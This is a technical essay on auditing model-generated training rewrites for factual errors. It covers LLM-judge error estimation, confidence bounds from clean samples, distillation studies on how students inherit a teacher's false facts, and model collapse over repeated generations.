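PPI++ combines human labels with the judge's labels. It starts with the rate that people found in their sample, then adds a weighted difference between the judge's flag rate in the large sample and its flag rate in the human-labeled one. The weight is chosen to reduce the variance. In simulations from Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), PPI++ remained reliable as the judge got worse, while the Rogan–Gladen correction became unstable.

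The correction is very sensitive to specificity. If specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97 in our example, the estimate would fall from 3.9% to 1.3%. Fiedler shows that a judge's quality, measured as sensitivity + specificity − 1, can change much more than that from one model's text to another's. This measure is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3, an older member of its own family. Mistral Large, which comes from another company, showed a similar drop, from 0.38 to 0.09, so mistakes shared within the Gemma family may not fully explain the difference. A developer should therefore measure the judge on the teacher's own text, and again after changing the teacher, the prompt or the subject.

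No formula can correct the estimated defect rate when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of AI agents' conversations in which the judge reported no defects but people confirmed 23. Because the flag rate was zero, the corrected estimate was zero or below.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose people check *n* independently drawn claims and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

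*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a developer checks a sample of 300 claims and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A corpus of 200 million claims could still contain up to about two million errors. To lower the limit to about 0.1%, the developer would need to check about 3,000 claims and again find no errors.

This assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they catch only a share *s* of errors, the limit becomes 3/(*sn*). For a judge that catches one error in five, finding no errors in 300 claims still leaves an upper limit of about 5% on the error rate.

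The draws must also be independent, and rewrites of one root are not, because they share any errors in its enriched version. Suppose someone checks 320 rewrites made from eight enriched pages and finds no errors. Treating them as 320 draws would put the error rate below 1%. But there were only eight independent draws, so the result is consistent with errors in as many as 31% of enriched pages. Checking one rewrite from each of 320 pages would take about as long, and finding no errors would support the 1% limit.

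Errors within a rewrite can also be related, since a teacher that invents a year may invent an engineer to go with it. Reading a whole page to check only one claim would be wasteful, so the developer can check all 20 and account for the grouping afterwards. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of 82 papers and had far more pairs of comments than papers. To calculate uncertainty, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, kept all the comments on each, and recalculated the result 10,000 times, varying the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time. A developer can do the same, drawing root documents instead of papers.

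### Support and truth are different tests

Min and colleagues deliberately measured whether Wikipedia supports a fact rather than whether the fact is true. In a sample of 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, they found one where Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong, and several that were missing from the relevant pages but may still be true.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports the claim | A faithful rewrite | An error inherited from the page |
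| The page doesn't support the claim | A useful addition or correction | An error introduced by the teacher |

Isolating the errors that the teacher introduced requires checking both whether the source page supports each claim and whether the claim is true. Checking support first usually takes less work, because only claims that contradict the page or add to it then need outside evidence. A claim that contradicts the page can be a correction, for example if the page misstates a dam's height and the teacher gives the right one.

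The error rate also depends on which documents are counted. Yang and colleagues fact-checked the documents from their smaller SBP experiment and found errors in 15.1%, but they classed the factuality of another 34.4% as undefined. Excluding those documents raises the error rate to 23%.

True additions can be worth keeping. *Recycling the Web* (2025), which introduced REWIRE, trained seven-billion-parameter students on filtered web pages, with or without filtered rewrites. Adding the rewrites raised a student's score on one version of TruthfulQA from 36.1% to 40.6%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from added facts, but the rewrites' benefits outweighed the harm from any errors they contained on this test.

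Outside evidence will confirm some of the claims the teacher added, which can stay, and refute others, which should be removed. Many claims about obscure subjects will remain unsettled. If 15% of additions are false, an unsettled claim is still probably true, but that is a poor reason to repeat it in 40 texts, so it should be removed unless it is important.

### When the judge shares the teacher's mistakes

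The most serious weakness of this audit is that the judge may have learned the same falsehoods as the teacher. The judge may then accept 1931 even though the page doesn't give the year.

Min and colleagues tested ChatGPT as a judge of the biographies, with and without passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of facts it accepted.

| Writer of the biographies | Supported, according to people | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with passages |
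|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT checked biographies from memory, it accepted its own most readily and the most accurate ones least. This fits the idea of shared mistakes, since OpenAI made both InstructGPT and ChatGPT. However, PerplexityAI's web searches may also have found true details that ChatGPT didn't know. Checking against the passages removed most of the problem, although most of ChatGPT's remaining errors were unsupported facts that it accepted.

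An estimated score can also be close to correct when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. A judge that flipped a coin for each claim would have put InstructGPT's score at 50%, only 7.5 points too high. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an estimated rate, but when the developer deletes claims one by one, each error removes a true claim or keeps a false one.

More recent models also struggle without evidence. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) replaced words in Japanese newspaper articles to create realistic errors, such as wrong names, dates and units, then asked models to find the errors from memory. GPT-5.4 scored only 52% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged words that were wrong.

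The judge should always have the root document. It also helps if the judge must give an exact quotation for each claim it marks as supported, and software confirms that the quotation is in the document. In the reservoir example, no quotation would contain a completion year. Another program could list every number in the rewrite that isn't in the document. Such a program can't share the teacher's factual errors, but it makes other mistakes, such as rejecting a correct calculation. Hobbs and Hinson used a rule that compared numbers. In the cases it decided, it rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones.

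| Who or what checks | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from the teacher's family, with the page | Low | Additions that both models believe |
| Judge from another family, with the page | Low | Mistakes common to many models; single wrong details in long texts |
| Judge with dated, human-written sources | Moderate: a search and further reading for each added claim | Facts that nobody recorded; later events; errors in the sources |
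| Human experts | High | Details missed through fatigue; facts without accessible records |

There is little reason to use a judge from the teacher's own model family, since one from another family costs about the same. Huang and colleagues screened possible teachers with a judge that was not itself a candidate. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using a judge from another family reduces the risk that it shares the teacher's errors but doesn't remove it.

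Human checking is affordable for a sample, but not for a whole corpus. In 2023, Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check 26 to 41 facts, or 10 to 15 cents a fact. At that price, checking 2,500 claims would cost about $250 to $380, checking the four million additions in our example would cost $400,000 to $600,000, and checking all 200 million claims would cost at least $20 million. Specialists would cost more. Annotators also make mistakes. Two annotators gave the same label to between 88% and 96% of facts, depending on which system wrote the biographies, and three of the 30 unsupported facts mentioned above were annotation errors.

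Outside sources are the best check on shared beliefs, but the pages a search returns may also be generated. A travel site that gives 1931 may have taken the year from a chatbot or from the developer's own published rewrites. Because a date printed on a page is easy to change, the developer can limit the search to copies that a web archive captured before language models were widely used. These copies can't confirm recent events, and old pages may repeat one another, so the developer still needs to trace each one to its original source. GauntletScore counts evidence from the same origin only once, although this had little effect in the benchmark, where each claim came with its own source text.

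Human-written sources contain errors too. Iwamoto and colleagues studied 234 corrections published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, of which 24 concerned wrong dates and 29 wrong numerical values. The construction log is better evidence for the reservoir's completion year than a newspaper article about its anniversary.

### What to do with a flagged claim

A developer can delete the claim, have the teacher rewrite the passage, hedge the claim or drop the whole document.

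Deletion does the least damage to the rest of the text. A checker with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 would remove 4.5% of the claims in our example corpus, including about six million supported ones, and leave 800,000 of the four million additions. Some kinds of supported claim would be removed more often than others. When GauntletScore wrongly rejected claims about Wikipedia text, the cause was usually a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. A strict filter could therefore remove some of the varied wording that the developer wanted from rewriting.

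Rewriting with grounding keeps the text readable. The teacher gets the page again, along with the flagged claim and an instruction to state only what the page supports. Repeating this until the judge accepts the result is risky, because the surviving errors will be those the judge can't detect. The teacher may also pass the check by leaving out source content. In the screening by Huang and colleagues, one Qwen model invented less when it reasoned before rewriting, and its factuality score rose from 4.44 to 4.69 out of 5. But its rewrites shrank from 72% to 32% of the source's length, and its score for preserving medical content fell from 4.36 to 3.84.

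Padded text can also pass a factual check if each claim is supported. Amatya and colleagues examined a training method that rewards a model for each supported claim, and found that 36% of the resulting biographies included supported claims that were irrelevant to the request. A developer who regenerates text should therefore also check how much of the original page the new version covers and whether it stays on the subject.

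A hedge such as "probably completed in 1931" still contains the wrong year. If 40 rewrites repeated it, the student would still learn to associate the reservoir with 1931, though perhaps less firmly. "The page does not give the completion year" is better because it is true and leaves out the false year. A specific hedge makes sense when human-written sources disagree, and it should name those sources.

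Dropping documents is the most wasteful remedy if additions are spread evenly. With 20 claims per rewrite and 2% of them added, a third of all rewrites would contain at least one addition. The same judge would flag at least one claim in 60% of all rewrites, because it also raises false alarms. Dropping a document makes more sense when the source contains little useful information, as with the medical pages from which the teacher invented clinical stories.

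No published experiment seems to have compared these four remedies by training matched students. One of the closest is in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, by Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber. Their students learned to list the facts in a text, such as a person's birth date, from texts paired with correct lists. To imitate a teacher that adds facts to a text, they removed one item from each list that had at least two, so the text contained a fact its list lacked. The share of facts the student found fell from 93.0% to 73.9%. Adding facts of a kind the student was not supposed to list did little harm.

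This student learned to overlook facts rather than believe false ones, so the figures don't apply to a student that reads about the reservoir. Still, the result suggests checking first for the kinds of facts users will ask the student about.

*It's All Training* also provides indirect evidence about hedging. When the team trained a student on SYNTH without the reasoning that contains the marks of certainty and doubt, the student's TruthfulQA score fell by 9.1 points, while its recall of facts barely changed. Expressing uncertainty in the training text may have helped, but the team removed the reasoning and the marks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

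Until someone compares the remedies directly, a developer can reasonably delete unsupported facts from the enriched version, regenerate passages that no longer make sense, and drop pages that have too little content. Repairing the student later is not a reliable substitute. Amatya and colleagues applied five methods of factuality training to the same base model, and none clearly improved on it.

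## Testing the trained student for its teacher's errors

The filter described above would still leave 800,000 of the teacher's additions in a large corpus. The student won't learn all of them, so a developer has to test it after training to find out which ones it learned. Studies of distillation help the developer choose test questions, because they measure which of a teacher's errors the student learns and how the training method affects this.

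### One year or the whole distribution

Suppose again that the teacher gives 1931 a probability of 35%, 1934 a probability of 30%, and other years the rest. If the student trains on text in which the teacher wrote "1931", its loss on the year is −ln *p*(1931), which keeps falling until the student gives 1931 a probability of 100%. If it trains on the teacher's full probabilities, the loss is

−Σ *q*(year) ln *p*(year),

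where *q* is the teacher's probability for each year and *p* is the student's. This loss is lowest when the two match, so the student also ends up at 35% for 1931 and keeps the teacher's doubt.

Rewrites made separately from the original page can also preserve the doubt, because the first loss, averaged over many fresh draws, equals the second. Forty rewrites of one enriched version instead push the student towards 100% confidence.

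Passing on the teacher's full probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem. When the teacher turns the enriched version into an FAQ, its prompt already contains the year, so it gives 1931 a probability close to 100%. Its uncertainty shows only in the probabilities from the step where it first added the year. To preserve that uncertainty, the developer has to save those probabilities or recompute them with only the original page in the prompt.

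The measured benefits of full probabilities are small. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) finetuned students from three model families with and without a larger teacher's probabilities, then had them summarize news articles. On one set of articles, using the probabilities raised an automatic score for consistency with the article by 1.6 to 2.4 points at the best settings. A second measure of hallucination got slightly worse for some models. Both measures concern an article the student can see, so they don't show whether it learned fewer false facts.

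In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained ten small DistilGPT2 students on biomedical answers from a GPT-2 teacher, with one sampled answer per question. The students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's. Using five answers per question instead of one raised the similarity between the students' answers and the correct ones from 0.319 to 0.353. It also raised the correlation measure (*R*²) between the teacher's variability and the students' from 0.071 to 0.138, so most of the mismatch remained.

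In another of their experiments, however, 20 students trained on identical teacher answers varied about as much as the teacher, or very slightly more. The two results are hard to reconcile. Both come from very small, old models, and Cui and Pei compared the overall meaning of answers, which would hardly change if 1934 became 1931. The formulas above are a better reason than these experiments to expect overconfidence about a year.

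### Which errors the student copies

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) finetuned teacher models to stop after the seventh item about 20% of the time when asked to score a list of eight. The students almost never made this mistake before distillation. After training on text sampled from the teachers, they made it in 19% to 23% of their own samples, about as often as the teachers did.

The researchers also tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher's probabilities serve as a grade for every token. Developers can compare the two models' probabilities in two ways:

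forward KL divergence = Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*)

reverse KL divergence = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Within 42 training steps, the forward version raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 points, while the reverse version raised it by less than 0.05. The reverse version weights each token by the student's probability, so a token that the student almost never writes has little effect on training. The researchers calculate that if the teacher makes an error 20% of the time and the student makes it 0.07% of the time, the initial push towards that error is about 50 times weaker in the reverse version than in the forward version.

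This probably wouldn't protect a student from a wrong year. The reverse version passed on the error once a student was already making it in roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of samples, depending on the models, and a student could easily give a plausible year like 1931 a probability of 2% before reading any rewrites. Longer training also weakened the protection. In one setup, three of eight students acquired the error over 210 steps.

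These were mostly format errors, so they are an imperfect guide to false facts. In a test closer to an invented name, the teacher sometimes wrote a wrong ten-token identifier. Students trained with the forward version learned to depart from the real identifiers, but did not learn the teacher's wrong one. A student might similarly learn to make up an engineer for every dam without learning the names its teacher made up. A developer who searched the student's answers only for the teacher's invented names would miss the ones the student made up.

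A teacher's probabilities can also be confidently wrong. If a teacher is 95% sure of a wrong answer, training on its full probabilities will make the student 95% sure as well. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had teachers grade a student's right and wrong answers to the same questions. On SuperGPQA, a test of specialized knowledge, three Qwen teachers graded a wrong answer above a right one on 60% to 66% of questions, and the largest teacher did worst.

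### Doubt about true facts

A teacher's uncertainty can also weaken a student's knowledge of correct facts. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) studied this with a one-billion-parameter student that had already trained on four trillion tokens. The student then trained on another 60 billion tokens of selected web pages, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and other text. The teachers, which had 1, 7 or 13 billion parameters, wrote none of this text and only supplied probabilities for each next token.

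When training gave equal weight to the text and the seven-billion-parameter teacher, the student averaged 36.1% on reasoning tests, compared with 26.1% after ordinary training. Its factual recall was slightly lower, at 29.0% compared with 30.3%, and no version of distillation at this stage matched ordinary training on recall. For students trained from scratch, however, a moderate amount of distillation tended to improve both reasoning and recall.

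He and colleagues attribute the difference to which facts the student still had to learn. They divided test questions into fifths by how widely the teacher spread its probability over possible answers. By the end of its first training stage, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain, but only 5% in the fifth where it was least certain, so most of the remaining facts were ones the teacher could teach only weakly.

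For the most uncertain facts, the push towards the correct answer was about half as strong as in ordinary training, as we would expect from the equal weighting. If the teacher gives the correct answer almost no probability, only the half of the loss that comes from the text pushes the student towards it.

The researchers' remedy, Switch Distillation, uses the teacher's probabilities for the 20% of tokens where the teacher is most certain and ordinary training for the rest. This raised the average reasoning score to 44.7% while keeping factual recall at 29.3%. The method suits text that people wrote, which may contain facts the teacher hasn't learned. It could backfire on rewritten text. If the teacher gave "1931" a low probability but wrote it anyway, ordinary training would again teach the student that year without the teacher's uncertainty.

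### When the model is its own teacher

In some reinforcement learning, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and training makes the whole response more probable if the final answer is right. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether the model also learns false statements from its reasoning. In their example, a model considers the idea that Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects it, and answers correctly. The reward also applies to the rejected idea. Depending on the model and the subject, 27% to 55% of the sentences in rewarded reasoning contained a false statement.

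Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on either 3,609 questions about stories or 3,609 about general knowledge. For each question that a model answered correctly in some responses and incorrectly in others, they took one rewarded response and had GPT-4.1-mini find a false statement in it. They turned the statement into a multiple-choice question with the false answer and three alternatives, then tested copies of the model saved during training on it.

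For each copy, let *a* be 1 if it chose the false answer and 0 if it didn't. If the model wrote the false statement just after copy *t*, and the last copy is *n*, the memorization score is

*m* = (*a*ₜ₊₁ + … + *a*ₙ) / (*n* − *t*) − *a*ₜ.

Suppose a model writes "completed in 1931" between the second and third of eight saved copies. If the second copy chose another year and three of the six later copies chose 1931, the score is 3/6 − 0 = 0.5. The average score over all the statements is the change in recall, which can be expressed in percentage points.

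Recall of the rewarded false statements rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for false statements about questions the models never trained on. Statements from responses with wrong final answers generally scored close to zero or below, which suggests that the reward caused the increase.

The models learned retracted false statements almost as strongly as unretracted ones, with an average difference of 0.08 points. They also became less likely to reject the false answer. When "None of the above" was an option, they chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward.

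Learning was strongest on the hardest questions. The usual training method compares several responses to the same question, so when only one or two are right, it reinforces each of those more strongly, including any false statements they contain. Further training didn't remove the effect.

This should concern developers who train students on a teacher's reasoning, as the SYNTH team did. If the teacher considers 1931 before correctly settling on 1934, the student still trains on text that contains the wrong year. Atmakuru and Goyal studied reinforcement learning, so nobody knows yet whether students learn retracted guesses as well through ordinary training on another model's text.

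A multiple-choice test also has limits. A model that picks 1931 from four options might never write that year in an open answer. The models were already choosing their false statements 35% to 80% of the time just before the reward. If the true answer isn't among the options, the question tests only which falsehood the model prefers. In a sample of 200 general-knowledge questions, only 39 included the true answer as an option. On those 39, true answers fell from 27 to 15 during training, while false ones rose from 8 to 14.

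Other checks support the main result. Shuffling the options changed the scores by only 0.13 points on average. The probability that the models gave to the false statement on its own, without any options, also rose sharply after the reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training strengthens these errors, but it doesn't measure how often users would see them.

### Evidence that students drop errors

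Some researchers have reported that a student can be more accurate than its teacher. In *The Oracle and The Prism*, Zhang (2025) had an 11-billion-parameter teacher explain why a person might like a recommended film or local business, and trained a 140-million-parameter student, called Prism, on the explanations. Thirty graduate students rated, from 1 to 5, how well each model's explanations fitted the facts of the person's history. For films, Prism scored 4.12 and the teacher 2.92.

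Zhang concludes from three examples that the student had learned to correct its teacher's false statements. In the first, the teacher says that *Back to the Future* was influenced by *The Phantom Menace*, a film that came out 14 years later, while the student calls it a science fiction film from 1985. In the second, the teacher compares *American Pie* to *The Shining*, while the student says only that it is a comedy like others the person has seen. In the third, however, the student repeats the teacher's odd statement that *Sixteen Candles* "is based on teen angst".

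A simpler reason for the ratings is that a vague explanation contains fewer claims that can be wrong. Without training on the teacher's text, the same small model produced sentences like "Back to the Future is a great movie" and still scored higher than the teacher on faithfulness, at 3.20. Prism scored much higher than 3.20, so its training clearly helped, but the ratings don't show that Prism corrected particular errors. Prism also made errors of its own, such as describing *Seven Samurai* as a comedy about sex and relationships.

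Zhang suggests that a small student can't reproduce everything its teacher wrote, so it learns the common patterns and ignores odd mistakes. He didn't test this by varying the student's size. The idea is plausible for an error that appears once among hundreds of thousands of explanations. It gives little reason to expect the student to ignore the wrong year for the reservoir, because 40 rewrites turn that year into a common pattern.

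### Questioning the finished student

The developer can start with the false additions that the audit found. For each one, the test needs the false value, the true value if known, and the number of texts that repeated the error. The test should also cover correct facts from the same pages, such as the dam's height, because a student that never outputs "1931" may have learned nothing about the reservoir.

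| Type of question | Example | Sign that the student learned the error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | When was the reservoir completed? | "1931" |
| Recognition | Was it completed in 1931? (Separately: in 1934?) | "Yes" to 1931, even if it also says "yes" to 1934 |
| Choice | 1928, 1931, 1934, 1937, or don't you know? | It picks 1931 instead of admitting doubt |
| Indirect | How old was the dam in 2021? | "90 years" |
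| Comparison | Is it older than a reservoir completed in 1932? | "Yes" |
| Open writing | Write a short history of the reservoir. | It includes 1931 or something inferred from it |
| Challenge | The construction log gives 1934. Which year is right? | It defends 1931 |

The recognition questions are especially important after a correction, since a student can learn the corrected year and still confirm the old one. Indirect questions matter most when the rewrites were varied, because variety helps a student both recall a fact and use it, as *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* showed.

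The developer should also challenge the student's correct answers, for example by claiming that the dam's true height is 33 meters. A student that gives way whenever someone disagrees will drop 1931 when challenged, and so appear to have believed the error only weakly. Only a student that keeps its correct answers and drops the false ones is weighing the challenges sensibly. Slocum and colleagues used similar tests of whether models hold to implanted facts.

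Testers should ask each question many times, with random sampling and in several wordings. Suppose the student gives the correct year, 1934, a probability of 40% and the wrong year, 1931, a probability of 35%. If the software always picks the most probable answer, the student will say "1934" every time and the error will go unnoticed, but with ordinary sampling about one user in three would get the wrong year. Li and colleagues found this pattern in their Qwen students, whose most probable outputs stayed almost perfect while their sampled outputs contained the teacher's error about as often as the teacher's own did.

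To find out whether the rewrites caused an error, the developer has to compare three students. The first trains on the original pages, the second on the pages and the rewrites, and the third on the pages and the rewrites with the teacher's added claims removed. All three should train on the same number of tokens. Suppose the teacher added the year 1931, and the students answer "1931" in 4%, 46% and 5% of samples, respectively. The added year then accounts for almost all of the increase. If the first student instead answers "1931" 40% of the time, it probably already had the same bias as its teacher, and cleaning the rewrites would help much less.

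Small differences between such students may be accidental. When Cui and Pei slightly changed the initial parameters of their language-model students, the students differed considerably more after training than before, so a developer should train several students of each kind if possible. Asking about more facts is also better than asking about one fact more often, because 1,000 answers about one reservoir concern only one error.

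Training three full-sized students is usually too expensive, so the developer can run the comparison with small ones, although larger students may learn the errors faster. The developer can also save copies of the main student before and after it trains on the rewrites and calculate Atmakuru and Goyal's memorization score for each false addition. The test should include equally plausible false values that no text gives, such as 1928. If the student's preference for those values rises as much as its preference for 1931, the wrong year in the rewrites probably didn't cause the increase.

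### Sixty rewrites against four sources

These tests can show that a student learned an error, but not whether it gave the teacher's rewrites less weight because they shared a source. An experiment with invented facts could test this. For each of 200 invented reservoirs, a researcher writes one report with a false completion year and has a teacher rewrite it 60 times. The researcher also writes four reports with another year, which counts as the true one. Each of these four has a different source, such as a newspaper, a construction log, a diary or a land survey. The student trains on the 60 rewrites and the four reports for each reservoir, mixed with ordinary text. The researcher then asks it when each reservoir was completed.

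The result can be compared with several ways of weighing the texts.

| What the student goes by | Weight of false year to true year | Probability of the false year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 60 to 4 | 94% |
| Logarithm of the number of texts, ln(1 + *n*) | 4.1 to 1.6 | 72% |
| Number of sources | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Bayes' rule | 1 to about 23,000 | Below 0.01% |

The last row uses the assumptions from the earlier newspaper example, under which each independent report multiplies the odds by 28.5. The true year has three more sources than the false one, which multiplies the odds in its favor by 28.5³, or about 23,000. So even a student that favored the true year by 4 to 1 would be far too cautious.

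Ordinary training favors the first row if the student can't tell the two kinds of text apart. A student that always gives the false year a probability of 94% has an average loss of about 0.23 on the year, compared with about 1.52 for one that gives it 20%. If the student can tell them apart, it can predict the false year in the rewrites and the true year in the other reports. The loss on these texts then doesn't determine which year the student will give when a user asks, so cues about the source could affect the answer.

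### What could give the common origin away

The rewrites might share unusual details, turns of phrase or the teacher's style, while each separate report would contain details that the others lack. The researcher could also label each text with its root source. But something in training has to teach the student to connect these features with reliability. The experiment should therefore have one version without labels, one with labels, and one that also trains the student on other invented facts, with later questions confirming the year that more sources gave. If only the last version helps, labels alone aren't enough.

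The most important control replaces the 60 rewrites with 60 separately sourced reports of the same false year. A student trained on the rewrites might choose the false year 72% of the time because extra repetitions have less and less effect, which could look like a partial discount for their common origin. If a student trained on the separately sourced reports also chooses it 72% of the time, students aren't discounting the rewrites for their common origin. The two sets need equally varied wording, because variety also affects learning.

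Other controls rule out simpler explanations:

- **Learning the four reports.** Some students should train on the four true reports alone. If they can't recall the year, a victory for the 60 rewrites means little. Ten passes over the data would raise the exposures to 600 and 40 without changing the number of sources.
- **Style.** The same teacher should rewrite each of the four true reports once. Otherwise the student could tell the two sides apart by whether a model wrote the text.
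- **The years themselves.** The researcher should record how probable the student finds each year before training, and swap the true and false years for half of the students.
- **Order.** The texts should appear in random order, since the student may remember late ones better.

The researcher should also record the probability the student assigns to each of the 20 years, because Krestnikov showed that comparing the true year with only one wrong year can overstate a preference for the truth.

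### The closest experiments so far

No published study seems to have run this comparison, but some have tested parts of it. In one experiment from *Taken out of context* (2023), models trained on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two named sources. They also trained on descriptions without a source, which agreed with one named source more often than the other. In every condition, the models learned to recall the more reliable source's description. A student can therefore work out from its training data which source to follow, at least when other texts repeatedly confirm one of them.

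*Formality is Favored* (2024) describes a similar experiment with conflicting biographies. When the rest of the data supported two types of source equally, the models showed almost no preference between them. As the balance shifted towards one type, they increasingly preferred it. At a ratio of nine to one, this preference for a named source grew until about the tenth pass through the data.

In the proposed experiment, this kind of learning would favor the false year, because the teacher's rewrites are the majority and agree with one another.

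There is some evidence that models can learn a better rule. The training against repetition in *Whose Facts Win?* used conflicts about only 12 entities, but it also worked for 361 others and for types of source not used in training. This result covers only claims repeated within a prompt.

The proposed experiment would take fairly little compute. At 300 tokens per text, the 200 reservoirs would need about 3.8 million tokens, or 38 million over ten passes. That is about twice the 20 million tokens of generated text that Slocum and colleagues used for a single false fact. The experiment would be worth repeating with students of several sizes, because among the models that learned to trust reliable tags, the larger ones did so more strongly.

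## Reusing model output over several generations

A student that has learned the wrong year for the reservoir may later become a teacher. It can then add 1931 to its own rewrites, even of pages that the first teacher never processed, and a third model can learn the year from those rewrites. The best-known research on such chains concerns model collapse, and much of it measures how well each generation predicts ordinary text. Those scores can stay good while a particular false claim spreads from one generation to the next.

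### How rare content disappears

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, traced collapse to three kinds of error that build up over generations. The main one comes from sampling. Suppose one text in 10,000 mentions a certain village, and the next model trains on 10,000 texts. The chance that none of them mentions the village is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the model can't learn about the village from its training data, and later models probably won't recover it. Errors also arise when a model is too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Finally, the training procedure may favor some patterns over others, however much data there is.

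Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model, and Wikipedia articles. After finetuning on the articles, the model generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block, and the next generation trained on these continuations. The researchers measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. Finetuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Later generations trained without any real text got worse, by an amount the paper gives ambiguously as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

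The ninth-generation model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with nonsense about jackrabbits with tails of various colors. But false statements in fluent prose appeared much earlier, when the model trained on real articles described an 18th-century church as dating from the late 19th century.

According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the time a chain of simple models takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. If facts behaved the same way, a wrong year in 40 rewrites would last about 40 times as long as a correct year on one web page, so collapse would remove obscure truths well before it removed an error that had been copied many times.

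### Keeping the original data

Developers usually keep their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained chains of small language models on children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous training set, the loss on test stories rose. When they added the output to all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell. Equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still made the models worse, though more slowly, so the larger training set doesn't fully explain the difference.

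They explain the difference with a linear model. Each generation fits a line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to a set of points, then generates new points from that line with fresh random noise. Let *E* be the expected squared error of the first model, which trains on real data. If new points replace old ones, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the error of the *n*th model is

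*E* × *n*.

If the points accumulate, those added at stage *i* make up only 1/*i* of the data at that stage. Their noise therefore moves the line by only 1/*i* as much and adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total is

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

For the fifth model, this gives 5*E* with replacement and 1.46*E* with accumulation. With accumulation, the value never exceeds (π²/6)*E*, or about 1.64*E*, however long the chain.

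Accumulation doesn't always work this well. The same researchers' image models still got slowly worse and stopped generating details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which accumulating too much synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so the experiment shows that accumulation kept the models close to starting data that was itself model output, and it would preserve any errors in that data too.

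The bound also assumes that each generation's noise is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that every generation of synthetic points shifts the line by the same amount *b*, much as a series of teachers might all date reservoirs from the start of construction. The total shift after *n* models is then

*b* × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*),

which is 1.28*b* for the fifth model and has no upper limit, although it grows slowly. Keeping the old data averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't average out a mistake that every generation repeats.

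The original page about the reservoir doesn't give the year. If five generations each add 40 rewrites, the accumulated data will contain 200 texts with the wrong year, 1931, and none with the right one.

### Checking the text between generations

A developer can also check synthetic data before reusing it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when this is enough for a simple model that sorts examples into two classes. Let *p* be the share of synthetic examples with the wrong label, φ the chance that the checker keeps a correct example, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones after checking if (1 − *p*)φ is greater than *p*ψ, or

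*p* < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

A checker that keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones can tolerate up to 75% wrong labels. With unlimited data, the trained model is perfectly accurate below this limit and always wrong above it.

Another experiment used a model that calculates the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original model. Keeping only answers within 1% of the correct values nearly doubled the accuracy. In a test with news summaries, Llama-2 was better than Llama-3 at selecting useful training examples from Llama-2's own output, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries.

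The formula is less encouraging in the reservoir case. It applies to a general rule that a model learns from many examples, so correct examples can outweigh wrong ones. For a single fact that all 40 rewrites get wrong, *p* is 100%, and there are no correct examples to keep. The analysis also assumes that the checker judges each example independently, but a judge that accepts 1931 in one rewrite will probably accept it in the rest.

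*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved for linear regression that retraining a model on checked output over many generations can improve it at first but eventually moves it to the checker's beliefs, including the wrong ones. The paper's experiments with image models and a small language model fit this pattern.

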